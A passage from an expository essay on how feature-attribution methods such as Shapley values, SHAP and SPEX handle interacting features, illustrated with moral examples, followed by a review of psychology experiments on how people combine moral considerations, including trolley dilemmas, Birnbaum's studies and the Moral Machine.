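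If the surgeon never made the incision, the verdict would rise from −10 to 0, and the same cut outside surgery would score 10. Someone who sees only the scores, 0 for the cut and −10 for surgery, would probably conclude that the cut is irrelevant and that surgery is good in itself. They would therefore expect the verdict to stay at −10 without the incision and the cut outside surgery to score 0.

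The missing information is the interaction of −20. The Shapley value splits it equally, so cutting gets its own 10 plus half of −20, and surgery gets its own 0 plus the other half. That may be a fair way to share credit, but nobody can recover the −20 from the two shares. A completely different rule, on which anything that happens in surgery is good and cutting never matters, gives the same scores:

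| | 10K − 20KS | −10S |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Cutting only | 10 | 0 |
| Surgery only | 0 | −10 |
| Both | −10 | −10 |
| Shapley value of cutting when both are present | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of surgery when both are present | −10 | −10 |

A developer can't tell from these attributions whether the cut affects the model's output at all. If the developer already knew that the model was additive, the scores would be exactly right, because each feature's Shapley value would equal its fixed contribution.

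Researchers use a faithfulness score, R², to measure how much an explanation leaves out. They hide random groups of features, use the explanation to predict the model's output each time, and compare the squared errors with those from always guessing the average output. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. In the blade example, adding up the Shapley values predicts 0, 0, −10 and −10 for the four scenes, which gives an R² of 0. The best additive rule, 5 − 10S, reaches only 0.5.

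The fit can be worse than this on real models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP scores have had an R² below 0 on long texts, and uses a fitted additive rule as its point of comparison instead. Shapley values aren't designed to minimise the error that R² measures, so a low R² is only an objection to using them to predict what a model will do.

### The choice of baseline

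Scoring a feature in a real model requires deciding what it means for the feature to be absent. A baseline, which is an input or a collection of inputs, supplies the values that replace the feature's own. The scores for the surgeon's incision depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Cutting | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting and no surgery | 0 | −10 |
| The stabbing in the street | 0 | −20 |
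| The patient in the theatre before the incision | −10 | 0 |

If the baseline is the stabbing, cutting scores zero because both scenes contain a cut, and surgery accounts for the whole drop from 10 to −10. The cut accounts for the whole change, and surgery scores zero, if the baseline is instead the patient before the incision. Both rows are correct, but they explain different comparisons. The first, for example, explains why the verdict is −10 rather than the stabbing's 10.

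SHAP usually averages over a baseline drawn from the training data. If nine in ten baseline scenes were stabbings and the rest were patients awaiting an incision, cutting would get −1 and surgery −18. With the proportions reversed, cutting would get −9 and surgery −2, even for the same model and photograph.

Other methods use a single neutral input, such as an all-black image. Programs that explain language models often replace a word with a marker for an unknown word, but this removes information about the feature rather than making the feature absent. Hiding "consenting" in "a consenting patient" leaves open whether the patient consented, while replacing it with "unwilling" means that the patient did not. A model's output could reasonably be very different in these two cases, so the attribution for "consenting" depends on which replacement the program uses.

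The scores also depend on which features are listed. Suppose consent becomes a third feature, and surgery makes a cut good only if the patient has agreed, so that W = 10K − 20KSC. With a baseline of no features, the Shapley value divides the joint term among three features instead of two. Cutting now scores about 3.3, and surgery and consent score about −6.7 each. Adding consent to the description leaves the verdict on the incision at −10 but changes cutting from irrelevant to mildly wrong.

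Different methods can give the same features different scores. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* tested attributions for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder.

 In this 2026 study, two methods based on the model's slopes agreed closely with each other but only moderately with SHAP.

### What attributions can't reveal about a model

SHAP shares two properties with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the input. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, as they do in every row of the baseline table. The second is linearity, which means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

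*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any method with both of these desirable-sounding properties can be no better than random guessing for finding out what a model does when a feature changes.

To see why, suppose two models score the wrongness of a shove by its force alone, with no force as the baseline. The rising model gives one point per unit of force. The peaked model gives 1.5 points per unit up to a force of 4, then takes off one point for each further unit. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 5 for a force of 5. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference between those scores, so it is 5 for both models. But a slightly harder shove gets a higher score from the rising model and a lower score from the peaked one, so the attribution doesn't show the slope at 5. Linearity extends the argument to inputs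 with many features, because it requires a method to give a feature that doesn't interact with the others the same attribution it would get by itself.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain ones that behave in any given way near the input and follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

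Under these assumptions, for any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, there are two models that respond in those ways but have the same attribution for that feature. Suppose a test uses only the attribution and has at least an 80% chance of detecting that the feature matters in every model where it does. Then there is also a model where the feature doesn't matter and the test has at least an 80% chance of giving a false positive.

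The theorem doesn't strictly cover a yes-or-no feature like cutting, because the proof needs a feature with more than a few possible values. But the two rules with identical Shapley values show that the same failure can occur with yes-or-no features.

People do draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. In the blade example, the same reasoning would imply that cutting never matters.

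The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions often fail on randomly drawn curves and trained models. They proved that, for a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could identify which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

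The image results are less relevant to moral judgments than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely matters to anyone. An attribution for a whole object, such as a knife, could be more informative, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The theorem also leaves several ways of learning about a model. If the model is linear, complete and linear methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change, the model's slope at the input shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. A user can always change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that random checks like this can be made as reliable as the user likes, provided there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. In their example, the user wants to know whether 5% changes to ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect such an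 effect over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five runs, so most of the 20,000 are needed because the features are checked jointly.

For yes-or-no features, direct testing can take only a few model runs. Two runs on the theatre scene, one with the incision and one without, show how the incision affects the judgment there, and two more show how a cut affects it in the street. But the user has to know which comparison to run, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature.

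*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) directly tests explanations of language models. Its system finds surprising behaviour, edits the prompt and records whether the behaviour changes. AI agents were asked to predict the results, and those with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than those that had only read the transcript. The study did not test Shapley values, but it shows that an explanation can seem informative without helping anyone predict what a model will do.

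### Scores for groups of features

An obvious remedy is to report the interactions as well, using an interaction index, which scores groups of features. For a pair, it uses the contrast that gave −20 for the blade. For larger groups, it extends the same pattern of adding and subtracting outputs, so a group of three requires eight outputs.

The contrast may depend on which other features are present, so interaction indices average it over these contexts, each with its own weights. Here too, the average can hide a dependence on context. In the rule with consent, the interaction between cutting and surgery is −20 if the patient has consented and 0 if not. The Shapley interaction index for the pair is −10, which matches neither case. The reader needs the three-way term to see that the interaction depends on consent.

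The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. An input of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five, and calculating their scores exactly requires the model's output for all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the words. Before 2025, methods that listed every possible interaction were practical only up to about 20 features.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that looks for a few separate groups of features and gives each group one score. It calculates the contrast for every pair of features twice, once with all the other features as they are in the input and once with them set to the baseline. It ranks the pairs by the average of the two squared contrasts, then merges the top pairs that overlap. If cutting interacts with surgery and surgery interacts with consent, all three become one group. For n features, the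 number of model runs grows as n², much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

The score for a group is the model's output with only that group present, minus its output on the baseline. For cutting and surgery together, the score is −10 − 0 = −10, not −20. Tsang and colleagues argue that the strength of an interaction differs from the group's contribution. Their example is the words "bad" and "awful" in a film review. The second word lowers the model's output less than it would alone, so the interaction is positive, but a reader who sees a positive score for "bad, awful" will naturally think the model took the words as praise.

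For the surgeon, Archipelago in effect merges two features into one, "surgical cutting". This describes the scene correctly, and the scores of separate groups still add up to the verdict, but the reader can't see that the cut alone would have scored +10. If most features in a moral case interact with at least one other, merging could also put the entire case into a single group, and the explanation would then just repeat the verdict.

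Tsang and colleagues compared the highest and lowest tenth of each method's scores with people's ratings of phrases in film reviews. Archipelago's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.84, against 0.29 for one Shapley-based interaction index and about zero for another. It was also the best at picking out the image segments that belonged to the object the model had named. These tests favour a method whose scores match human ideas about what a phrase means. They don't show that the method describes the model more accurately, since a model might classify a review correctly for reasons that no person would give.

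### SPEX and the altered trolley problem

SPEX, a method Kang and colleagues published in 2025, can find interactions among about 1,000 features if only a few interactions matter and each involves only a few features.

The program hides selected groups of words or image patches and records the model's output each time. It then uses a Fourier transform to write each output as a sum of terms, one for each possible group of features. A group's term equals its coefficient if an even number of its features are present, and minus its coefficient if an odd number are. For the blade, the coefficient is 5 for surgery, −5 for cutting and surgery together, and 0 for every other group. In the street, cutting is present and surgery is absent. Surgery's term is therefore 5, since zero is even, and the pair's term is −(−5) = 5. They add up to the correct score of 10.

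With 1,000 words there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible terms, so the program can't estimate them one at a time. It finds the large ones in four steps:

1. It chooses the hiding patterns so that the terms fall into 256 bins, and the outputs reveal the total in each bin. Since few terms are large, many bins contain at most one large term.
2. It shifts the patterns in a planned way. Each shift either flips the sign of a term or leaves it alone, depending on which features are in its group, so the sequence of signs identifies the group.
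3. Small terms in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. The program corrects these errors with a code that engineers developed for sending digital messages over noisy channels.
4. It subtracts each term it has identified from the other bins that contain it. This may leave another bin with only one large term, so the program repeats the process until it finds no more. It uses three different arrangements of bins to make this more likely.

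Kang and colleagues' settings require about 38,000 model runs for a 1,000-word input, according to their approximate formula. On long inputs, the recovered terms predicted the model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score one feature at a time. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

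The paper's moral example is an altered trolley problem. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and someone can divert it by pulling a lever. In the altered version, it is heading away from the five people, who are tied to the track. The person near the lever hasn't stretched, so pulling it may cause them some physical strain. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to the statement that the person should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "True", since pulling the lever risks minor strain for no apparent benefit.

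GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, answered "False" 92.1% of the time. To explain this, Kang and colleagues hid different sets of words and measured how strongly the model favoured "True" over "False". SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that this word was mainly responsible for the mistake. SPEX found a strong negative interaction among the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem, in which those words appear together.

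In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) later tested the two explanations by editing the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect on the answer, but when they replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate fell almost to zero.

This direct test, of a kind the impossibility theorem does not rule out, is good evidence that SHAP's scores pointed to the wrong repair. It is weaker evidence for a four-way interaction, because the words "pulling" and "lever" alone might have triggered the mistake. Replacing only those two words would help to settle this. The failure rate also comes from one old model on one prompt, so it is weak evidence about current models.

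The result also concerns words more than moral considerations. Replacing words with synonyms doesn't change the moral facts of the case, so a model that based its answer on those facts would give the same answer to both versions. Pulling the lever is pointless because the trolley is heading "away" from the people, but that word isn't part of the four-way interaction. SPEX seems to have identified how the model recognised a famous puzzle, which is useful for debugging but doesn't describe how the model combines moral reasons.

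Kang and colleagues also applied both methods to a vision-language model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. They divided the image into 48 patches and blurred different sets of them. SHAP highlighted the dog and the ball. SPEX also found that the two together contributed much more to the description than the sum of their separate effects. It found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, because each part added less when another was already visible. An interaction may therefore mean only that two features carry the same information, not that context has changed what a feature counts for.

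### Faster successors

Tens of thousands of runs are impractical for many large models. ProxySPEX, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs about a tenth as many. It hides random sets of features, trains small decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets with inputs of roughly 60 to 500 features, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful to the model than those of a fitted additive rule. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after the additive rule had stopped, which suggests that the additive rule's remaining errors came from interactions.

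ProxySPEX works because large interactions in language models usually contain smaller ones. If three words matter jointly, some pairs of them usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also important. Part of this pattern may come from the mathematics. A rule that responds only when four words are all present has a Fourier term for every subset of the four, so even a single joint condition looks like a hierarchy.

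The two-switch bomb from Keeling's argument lacks this structure. There is reason to panic if exactly one villain succeeds, so the only large interaction is between the two villains, and neither has a term of its own. If both succeed, each has a Shapley value of 0. Decision trees are built one split at a time, and splitting on either villain alone doesn't improve the prediction. The trees could therefore easily miss the pair among hundreds of other features. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does worse on rules of this general kind. A moral rule on which one circumstance exactly reverses the effect of another could cause the same problem.

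ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also trains decision trees to imitate the model, but it can calculate a wider range of interaction indices from them, and much faster. In tests on 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, its estimates had lower error than those of ProxySPEX and the best older method, often by several orders of magnitude. It can handle more than 1,000 features.

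The researchers measured those errors against exact interaction values where they could calculate them, which for most kinds of model was only on inputs of at most 25 features. Thies and colleagues also point out that interactions read off the trees describe the trees, not the original model. ProxySHAP can estimate the difference and correct for it, but the correction becomes noisy as the number of features and the size of the interactions grow. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. On a long text, then, the user normally sees the trees' interactions and has to check separately how well the trees imitate the original model.

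### Whether people can read the interactions

Defenders of these methods say that nearly all interaction terms are close to zero, so a short list can replace the full one, which might be too long to be any better than the model itself. In the ProxySPEX experiments, about 200 terms matched the faithfulness of the full set. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* takes a similar approach with two kinds of term, one for when all the words in a group are present and one for when any of them is.

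A 2026 paper on how fine-tuning changes language models cites a proof that such terms can reproduce a model's output whichever words in a given input are hidden.

Any table of outputs can be written exactly as a sum of joint terms, as in Fehige's example of murder and punishment, so exact reproduction is less impressive than it sounds. The number of terms needed matters more, and it has to be measured for each model and input. The terms also describe only one input with parts of it hidden, so they don't predict what the model will do with a new case that contains other words.

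The number of terms also depends on the mathematical language. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer only when four particular words all appear. If each term applies when every word in a group is present, one term describes this. The Fourier language of SPEX needs sixteen, one for each subset of the four words, including the empty one. The blade example needs two terms in either language, but 10K − 20KS is much easier to put into words: cutting is wrong, except in surgery, where it is good. Few people would work that out from Fourier terms, which depend on whether an odd or even number of features is present. Programs can convert one form into the other, so designers of explanations can choose the more readable one.

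High-order terms are hard to interpret, even in a convenient form. A negative four-way interaction means that the four features together produce a lower output than their separate effects and smaller interactions would predict. To work out what happens when one of the four is missing, the reader has to add up all the remaining terms. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to parse than single scores, and Kang and colleagues say going through them by hand can be slow. Both groups call for better ways of displaying them. Their faithfulness tests measure how well the terms predict a model's output, and a set of 200 terms can do that very well even if no one can follow them.

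For a pair of features, a display could leave out interaction terms and show the effect of one feature in each setting. For example, it could show that cutting adds 10 in the street and subtracts 10 in the theatre. This takes two numbers instead of one, but readers can see the reversal without doing any arithmetic. Three interacting features require four settings and ten require 512, so someone has to choose which settings to show.

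## Experiments on how people combine moral considerations

The simplest way to test whether people add moral considerations together is to change one feature in several settings and check whether their ratings shift by the same amount each time. A factorial experiment does this by testing every combination of a few features, as in the table for the blade.

### Personal force and intention

Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. Most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this also kills one person and saves five. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) tested two of the differences between these cases. The first is intention. The man on the footbridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. The second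 is personal force, which is present when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's muscles. Pushing someone with a pole counts as personal force, but shooting them doesn't.

The researchers first separated the effect of personal force from the effects of touch and distance. People recruited in public places in New York and Boston each read one version of the footbridge case and rated the acceptability of the agent's action on a nine-point scale. In the four versions, the agent pushed the victim by hand (154 people), pushed him with a pole (72), dropped him through a trapdoor with a switch beside him (160), or dropped him with a remote switch (82). Touch and distance made no significant difference. People rated using the pole 0.4 standard deviations less acceptable than using the nearby switch.

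A second set of cases gave a similar result. To save five drowning swimmers, someone must get rid of a speedboat passenger who can't swim. On a seven-point scale, where 1 is "forbidden" and 4 is "permissible", 91 online volunteers gave average ratings of 2.28 to pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 to pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he tumbled off the back.

The harm is a means in all these cases, so they can't show whether personal force also matters when it is a side effect. A further experiment gave each of 366 people one of four dilemmas:

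- Loop (152 people): Joe turns the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five. It hits a person on the loop, whose body stops it. The harm is a means, without personal force.
- Loop with a weight (74): the same, except that a heavy weight behind the person stops the trolley. The harm is a side effect, without personal force.
- Collision (70): Joe runs across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and knocks someone off on the way. The harm is a side effect, with personal force.
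- Push (70): Joe has to push the person out of the way to reach the switch. The researchers counted this as intended harm with personal force.

The push got significantly lower ratings than each of the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. Personal force and intention therefore interacted (p = 0.006), but the effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation left after accounting for the other factors.

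Greene and colleagues then reanalysed ratings of 19 dilemmas from an earlier study. Higher numbers mean more permissible.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| Harm is a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Personal force lowers the rating by 0.66 when the harm is a means. When it is a side effect, the rating is 0.28 higher with personal force, a difference small enough to be chance. The interaction contrast is 2.92 − 3.58 − 4.53 + 4.25 = −0.94, so no additive rule fits, but one joint term is enough. If M is 1 when the harm is a means and F is 1 when there is personal force, then

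rating = 4.25 − 0.67M + 0.28F − 0.94MF.

This is a finite rule in the second grade of decomposability, though it could be simpler if stated in terms of different features. Greene and colleagues suggest that part of the mind monitors plans and rejects any plan to achieve a harmful goal through the direct use of one's own muscles. Intended harm by personal force would then be a single compound feature. It can't be the only feature that matters, because intention made a difference in the 19 dilemmas even without personal force (3.58 against 4.25).

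If personal force has no effect on ratings of harm that is a side effect, a different rating scale could not remove the interaction, because equal ratings stay equal on any scale. But the experiments can't show that the effect is exactly zero. People may also have been reluctant to rate actions far above "permissible", which would compress the differences between ratings in the top row of the table.

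The two features also don't explain all the ratings. Dropping someone through the trapdoor got about 5 out of 9, much like Joe's push, although the trapdoor involves no personal force. Greene and colleagues suggest that people count the drop onto the tracks as an additional intentional harm, and that Joe's push seems less bad because he does not use the victim to stop the trolley. Each suggestion adds a feature to the rule. Dancy would expect the list of features to keep growing, but two additions are little evidence that it will.

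Small changes in wording or procedure may matter too. Earlier studies found that people judged the loop case worse than the loop case with a weight. Greene and colleagues attribute this to a description that called the victim in the loop case a "heavy object". Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues found in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that people who considered two dilemmas together stopped relying on intention. Some favoured acting in both cases to save more lives, and others rejected acting in both. Participants in the personal force experiments saw only one dilemma each, so the interaction may describe people's first reactions better than the principles they would settle on after comparing cases.

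These results don't show that personal force is a moral reason. Many philosophers defend the view that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, partly on the ground that it seems intuitively right. Greene and colleagues argue that their results challenge this defence, because the intuition depends partly on whether the agent used muscular force, which few philosophers would call morally important. Someone who compared only the two side-effect cases could wrongly conclude that personal force never affects people's judgments, which is the mistake Kagan warned about.

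### Judging several deeds together

Other experiments ask people to judge several deeds at once. Suppose littering scores −4, a small lie −1, picking up as much litter as one dropped +4, and picking up twice as much +8. The table shows the overall score under four rules, the last of which is an average that counts each wrong three times as much as a good deed.

| Deeds | Sum | Average | Worst deed only | Weighted average |
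|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littering | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Littering and a small lie | −5 | −2.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Littering, then picking up as much | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Littering, then picking up twice as much | 4 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

Under the averaging rule, a small lie counts against a person who has done nothing else, but it makes someone who has done something worse, such as littering, look better because it raises their average. A simple rule can therefore reverse the effect of an act depending on context.

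To tell whether people add or average the moral values of someone's deeds, researchers have to vary the number of items. If everyone has done the same number of deeds, averaging with fixed weights is the same as adding on a different scale. With two deeds, for example, each contributes half its value. An irrelevant fact, which scores 0, leaves a sum unchanged but moves an average towards zero. *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports that irrelevant information influences judgments of moral character, which is a problem for the view that people add.

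In *Morality Judgments* (1972), the psychologist Michael Birnbaum tested both rules on pairs of wrongs. First, 81 students rated 16 acts one at a time, on a scale where lower numbers meant worse acts. The average ratings ranged from 8.79 for keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to 1.95 for poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks. Another 100 students rated how wrong it would be to do both acts in each of 25 pairs, and 38 more did the same for 64 pairs.

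Replacing one act in a pair with a worse one lowered the rating less when the other act was already serious. If the students had added or averaged with fixed weights, the rating would have dropped by the same amount whatever the other act was. The ratings of 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this interaction, so it occurs within individual people. The trolley experiments could not show this directly because each participant gave only one rating.

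The limits of the response scale could have produced the same pattern, so Birnbaum checked for this. The interaction remained when he removed the pairs containing either of the two worst acts, when he changed the labels to leave more room at the bad end, and when he mathematically rescaled the ratings.

The ratings fell below the average of the two acts, towards the worse one. For littering and a small lie, this would mean a score between −2.5 and −4. Birnbaum found that a rule using the gap between the two acts as well as their average cut the squared error by more than half. He considered several explanations. People may give serious wrongs more weight because such acts call for punishment, or because they are rarer and so more informative. They may also have a clearer idea of how bad a serious wrong is than of how bad a mild one is, and so choose an overall score that is plausible for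 both.

In a 1974 study by Riskey and Birnbaum, cited by Zhang and colleagues, participants judged how commendable or reprehensible a person would be for carrying out a set of actions. The worst deed dominated their judgments, but good deeds partly compensated for it. This result rules out both a simple sum of the deeds and the rule that only the worst deed counts.

Nine later studies by Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, support four principles:

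- Partial offsetting: a good deed reduces the blame for a comparable wrong but does not cancel it. Someone who litters and then picks up as much is still somewhat blameworthy.
- Diminishing sensitivity: a larger good deed helps little more than a smaller one, so picking up twice as much litter earns little extra credit.
- Temporal asymmetry: people judge someone more favourably for littering and then cleaning up than for cleaning up and then littering.
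- Act congruency: a good deed earns more credit if it makes up for a similar harm.

The weighted average in the table reproduces the first two results. Picking up as much litter as the person dropped improves the score by 2, and picking up twice as much adds only 1 more. The average can't reproduce the other two results because it leaves out the order of the deeds and how similar they are. Reproducing those would require a rule that includes the order and a joint term for matching deeds, but the rule could still be finite and fairly short.

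Johnson and Ahn argue that people treat deeds largely as evidence of character. In some of the studies, changing what participants believed about someone's character changed how much they blamed that person. Inferences about character could explain the interactions even if the moral importance of each deed stays the same. For example, after seeing one good deed, an observer may learn little more about the person's character from a second.

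*Moral contamination* (2022) suggests that a person's ethical history affects how good their good deeds seem, but not how bad their bad deeds seem. If this is right, a bad deed is closer to a local feature than a good deed is.

Researchers have also asked how people combine traits such as honesty and loyalty when judging someone's character. The Cognitive Science Society's *How do we decide if someone is a good or bad person?* introduces five studies by Landy and Perry on which traits matter most and how people integrate conflicting information about them. Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that averaging describes these judgments well. In *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments*, Landy and Adriazola (2026) propose an average that gives negative information more weight, though they say the research behind this is limited.

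People may not use a single rule for all these judgments. In two experiments, *Different algorithmic models underlie virtue and vice attribution* compared averaging with Bayesian updating, in which people revise their beliefs according to how probable each piece of evidence is. People seemed to use different rules for virtues and vices, and the rule that fit best also depended on how the information was structured. The studies also measured different judgments, including ratings of two acts, blame for a person, and assessments of character. Even so, a finite rule can include conditions for switching between methods.

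### Why a good fit does not establish addition

In Birnbaum's 1972 experiments, the additive model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 and 0.95, although the ratings were clearly not additive. He warned that any model would correlate highly with the data if its predictions rose and fell with the value of each act. Adding, averaging and many kinds of interaction meet this condition.

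Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, made the point with invented data. Imagine that a clinician rates how neurotic patients are from two test scores. The first, X₁, runs from 1 to 8 and the second, X₂, from 1 to 3. The ratings follow the formula

rating = 30 + (X₁ − 6)(4 − X₂).

Three of the eight columns are enough to show the pattern.

| | X₁ = 1 | X₁ = 6 | X₁ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 1 | 15 | 30 | 36 |
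| X₂ = 2 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| X₂ = 3 | 25 | 30 | 32 |

Raising the second score from 1 to 3 adds 10 points to the rating when the first score is 1, changes nothing when the first score is 6, and subtracts 4 points when the first score is 8. No additive rule can produce this reversal. The best additive rule still correlates with the full set of ratings at 0.930, because most of the variation comes from the first score, and a higher first score always raises the rating.

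Comparing the correlations of rival models doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong model can have the higher correlation. Psychologists in the early 1970s used such comparisons to decide whether people add or multiply. Their multiplicative model assumed that the zero points of the original scales were correct. On Birnbaum's invented multiplicative data, its correlation was only 0.899, lower than the additive model's. On a second invented set, which was perfectly additive, the multiplicative model had the higher correlation, 0.998 to 0.933.

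Birnbaum recommended testing every combination of the features' values and plotting a separate line for each value of one feature. If people judge by adding up the features, the lines are parallel. Additive rules failed this test in his experiments on pairs of wrongs. The finding that averaging describes character judgments well needs the same check.

A later design can also separate adding from averaging. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked people how likely they would be to accept a new COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Participants saw each of these alone, in pairs and all together. Their answers ruled out both adding and constant-weight averaging, and supported an averaging model whose weights depend on the combination. The subject wasn't moral, but researchers could use the same design for moral judgments.

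### Fifteen million choices about driverless cars

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people whom a driverless car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. It has collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Each group was drawn from twenty types of character, such as a girl, a female doctor, a criminal or a dog.

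Their simplest model gives each type a value and adds up the values in each group. If the totals are L for the left group and R for the right, the predicted probability that a participant saves the left group is e^L / (e^L + e^R). A second version also subtracts a penalty if saving the group means swerving, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The researchers compared these models with a neural network, which could learn any interaction among the same inputs. The table gives the share of individual choices that each model predicted correctly. Except in the last row, the models were tested on dilemmas that were not in their training data.

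| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 0.630 |
| Summed values only | 0.719 |
| Summed values and both penalties | 0.756 |
| The same, plus six named contrasts between groups | 0.760 |
| The same, plus more contrasts and combinations of up to three features | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Lookup table of how people answered each dilemma | 0.804 |

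The additive model with both penalties has 22 adjustable numbers and performs only 1.2 percentage points worse than the neural network, which has more than 3,000. This is good evidence that a short rule can predict judgments on these dilemmas well, but by Birnbaum's argument it is weak evidence that people add up moral considerations.

The gap between 0.768 and 0.804 does not mean there are further interactions to find, because the researchers built the lookup table from the same choices it had to predict. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table was always right about it. The table was still wrong about a fifth of the time, since people disagree about the same dilemma.

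Agrawal and colleagues improved the additive model by looking for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the neural network's. They argue that this works better than looking for where its predictions differed most from the data, since many of those differences are noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did so. The neural network predicted 16.8% for the first dilemma, which is far more believable.

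The comparison revealed that the additive model made a systematic mistake in dilemmas where the car could stay on course and hit a human crossing illegally, or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. Most people saved the human, but the model often predicted the opposite, because the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers corrected this by adding a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals.

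To tell from the original inputs whether a dilemma sets humans against animals, a rule has to check which of the twenty character types are present. Agrawal and colleagues describe such contrasts as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions. Once someone has named the contrast, it is a single feature with a single weight. Searching all the possible interactions would have been hopeless, since there are more than 11,000 three-way interactions alone. With enough data, the neural network learned the contrasts without being given them. But the Moral Machine's designers had built the six named contrasts into the dilemmas, so suitable contrasts may be harder to find for cases that nobody designed.

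The later rounds suggested three subtler effects. The researchers tested these in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions beforehand, with 2,086 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, people chose whether to save a dog or a human. They saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than homeless men, old men and other adult men, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. The principle that favours humans over animals therefore needs an exception for criminals.

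The second experiment tested additivity directly. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman, and the researchers then add the same adult woman to both groups. On the additive model, her value cancels out and the choice should not change. People's choices stayed roughly the same when the girl's group was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the girl's group was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save it if it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules but not adults. Three of the four effects they predicted were significant, and so was one of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference.

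The third experiment used crossings with no signal. When the car was heading towards a woman or an athlete, people saved them at a rate about halfway between the rates for legal and illegal crossing. They treated a man or a large person in the car's path almost as if that person were crossing illegally. All eight predictions held up. The researchers tentatively suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save. If so, the lack of a signal doesn't have a fixed moral weight, because what people infer from it depends on who is crossing.

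All three effects are interactions simple enough to state in a sentence. They support the second or third grade of decomposability, at least for how people make these choices. Adding them to a model barely changes its overall accuracy, so a system that ignored them could score well and still misjudge particular groups of people.

### What listed features leave out

The Moral Machine gives participants the features of each case. It presents a pedestrian as a doctor or a criminal, for example, so participants don't have to work this out from clothes or behaviour. In ordinary life, much of the moral judgment may lie in deciding which descriptions apply. An experiment that supplies the descriptions can show how people weigh them, but not how people decide which ones apply.

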